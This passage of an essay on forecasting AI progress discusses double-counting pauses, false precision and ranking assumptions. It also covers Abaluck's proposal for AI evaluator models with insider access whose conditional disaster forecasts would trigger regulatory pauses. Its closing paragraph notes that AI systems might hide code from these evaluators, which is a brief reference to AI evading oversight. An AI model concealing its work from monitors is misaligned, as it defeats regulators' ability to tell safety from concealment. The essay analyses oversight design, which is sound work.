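The no-restraint branch is also disputed. thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lowering the figure in the table from 55% to 45% would reduce the combined chance for 2027 by seven percentage points, less than half the effect of the 30% chance of delay. Naam disagrees much more, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter real tasks than the benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the date depends more on the technical forecast than on what any government does.

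### Counting the same restraint twice

A forecaster who adds a political branch to a trend can count one policy twice, because the trend may already include its effects. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023. The United States limited chip exports in October 2022, so their trend already contains a little of the effect. The EU's duties on the largest models began later, so a forecaster can adjust for them without counting them twice.

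The risk of counting pauses twice is greater with capability trends measured in 2026, a year of repeated pauses. Suppose, for illustration, that an index of AI capability rose 12 points in a year during which developers stopped work for two months. They made that progress in ten months, so their unrestrained pace was 14.4 points a year. A forecast branch with no restraint should use 14.4, and one in which similar pauses continue should use 12. Reducing the 12 to 10 to allow for two months of future pauses would count the pauses twice, because the 12 already reflects them.

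The same mistake can affect a forecast labelled "as fast as technically feasible". If the forecaster extends a trend that includes pauses, they are forecasting continued mild restraint, and the label is wrong.

### Too many digits and too many caveats

The weighted EU figure is 123.3, but the political probabilities are too rough to justify even the 3 before the decimal point. Shifting up to ten percentage points between "stays" and "suspended" in either direction gives results from 107 to 140. It is fairer to report "about 120" and show the branches beside it. The same caution applies to technical branches. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a speedup of about 1.7-fold from METR's report on Anthropic.

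A forecaster with no view on the politics can publish the branches and the break-even chance without a combined figure. In the EU case, a reader would then only need to decide whether the chance of a higher threshold is above or below 18%.

The opposite failure is to list every way the forecast could go wrong. A forecast with seven hidden assumptions, each of which may hold or fail, has 128 possible branches, and nobody will read them. Multiplying the chance that an assumption fails by the change in the result gives a rough order of importance. For the EU count, using illustrative chances throughout:

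| Assumption that might fail | Chance | Change in the count | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission does not raise the threshold | 30% | −84 | −25 |
| The EU does not suspend the duties | 10% | −165 | −17 |
| Developers do not trim runs to stay below the threshold | 50% | −6 | −3 |

Trimmed training runs are the most likely of the three responses but hardly change the result, so they need a sentence at most. Raising the threshold and suspending the duties each need their own branch in the forecast.

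### Forecasts that change the response

A published forecast can alter the decision it describes. Kumar and Manning hope their counts will help governments prepare for more models, and a Commission official who reads that 165 models are coming may decide to raise the threshold. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If developers did pause, the milestone would probably not arrive in 2027. The forecast would then be untested, because it assumed no substantial slowdown, though critics might count it as a failed prediction.

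The effect would be strongest if a forecast had legal consequences. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside body run several AI forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months. A high enough estimate would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in developing frontier models, and human auditors could then assess the models' safety.

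Forecasts are used because if-then commitments take effect once a model has reached a capability, and by then a dangerous change may already have happened without anyone measuring it. Abaluck leaves the exact trigger for later work, though he says a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

The wording of these forecasts matters. Suppose a disaster has a 12% chance if development continues and a 1% chance if it stops, and the law requires a pause whenever the forecast is 10% or more. If the evaluators are asked for the plain chance of a disaster, no answer is right. If they answer 12%, the pause begins and the true chance becomes 1%. If they answer 1%, development continues and the true chance is 12%. The plain forecast would also fall as soon as a pause began, which would end the pause and bring back the danger.

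Abaluck avoids this by making the forecasts conditional. Evaluators would estimate the chance of disaster if current or planned research continued. During a pause, they would estimate the chance if research resumed. In the example, both estimates stay at 12% until something makes resuming safer. His template for each forecast specifies the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place and the model's causal role. One sample forecast gives the chance that, if OpenAI deploys a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, an incident to which the model contributes substantially will kill at least a million people within a year of that date.

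A conditional forecast can still be hard to check. If every estimate of 10% or more leads to a pause, the conditions for those estimates are never met and nobody can score them. Only the lower estimates can be compared with what happens, so regulators could not learn from experience whether the evaluators exaggerate large risks. Abaluck would therefore test them on events that happen more often, such as release dates, benchmark results and smaller security incidents. That would help, although an evaluator that predicts release dates well may still predict disasters badly.

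The evaluators are also limited by the accuracy of current models. Abaluck's analysis of forecasting contests suggests that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters. Inside information might close that gap, but he wants evidence that it does before anyone relies on the evaluators. In the meantime, he would add regular forecasts from people.

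Developers would also respond to the trigger. They might become more cautious to keep the estimates low, as Abaluck intends, or they might hide information from the evaluators, which he proposes to deter with audits and penalties up to criminal liability. AI systems might also hide code, and he doubts anyone can entirely prevent that. A falling estimate could therefore mean less danger or better concealment, and regulators would need the audits to tell which. The forecast should also list among its assumptions the chance that the evaluators saw everything.
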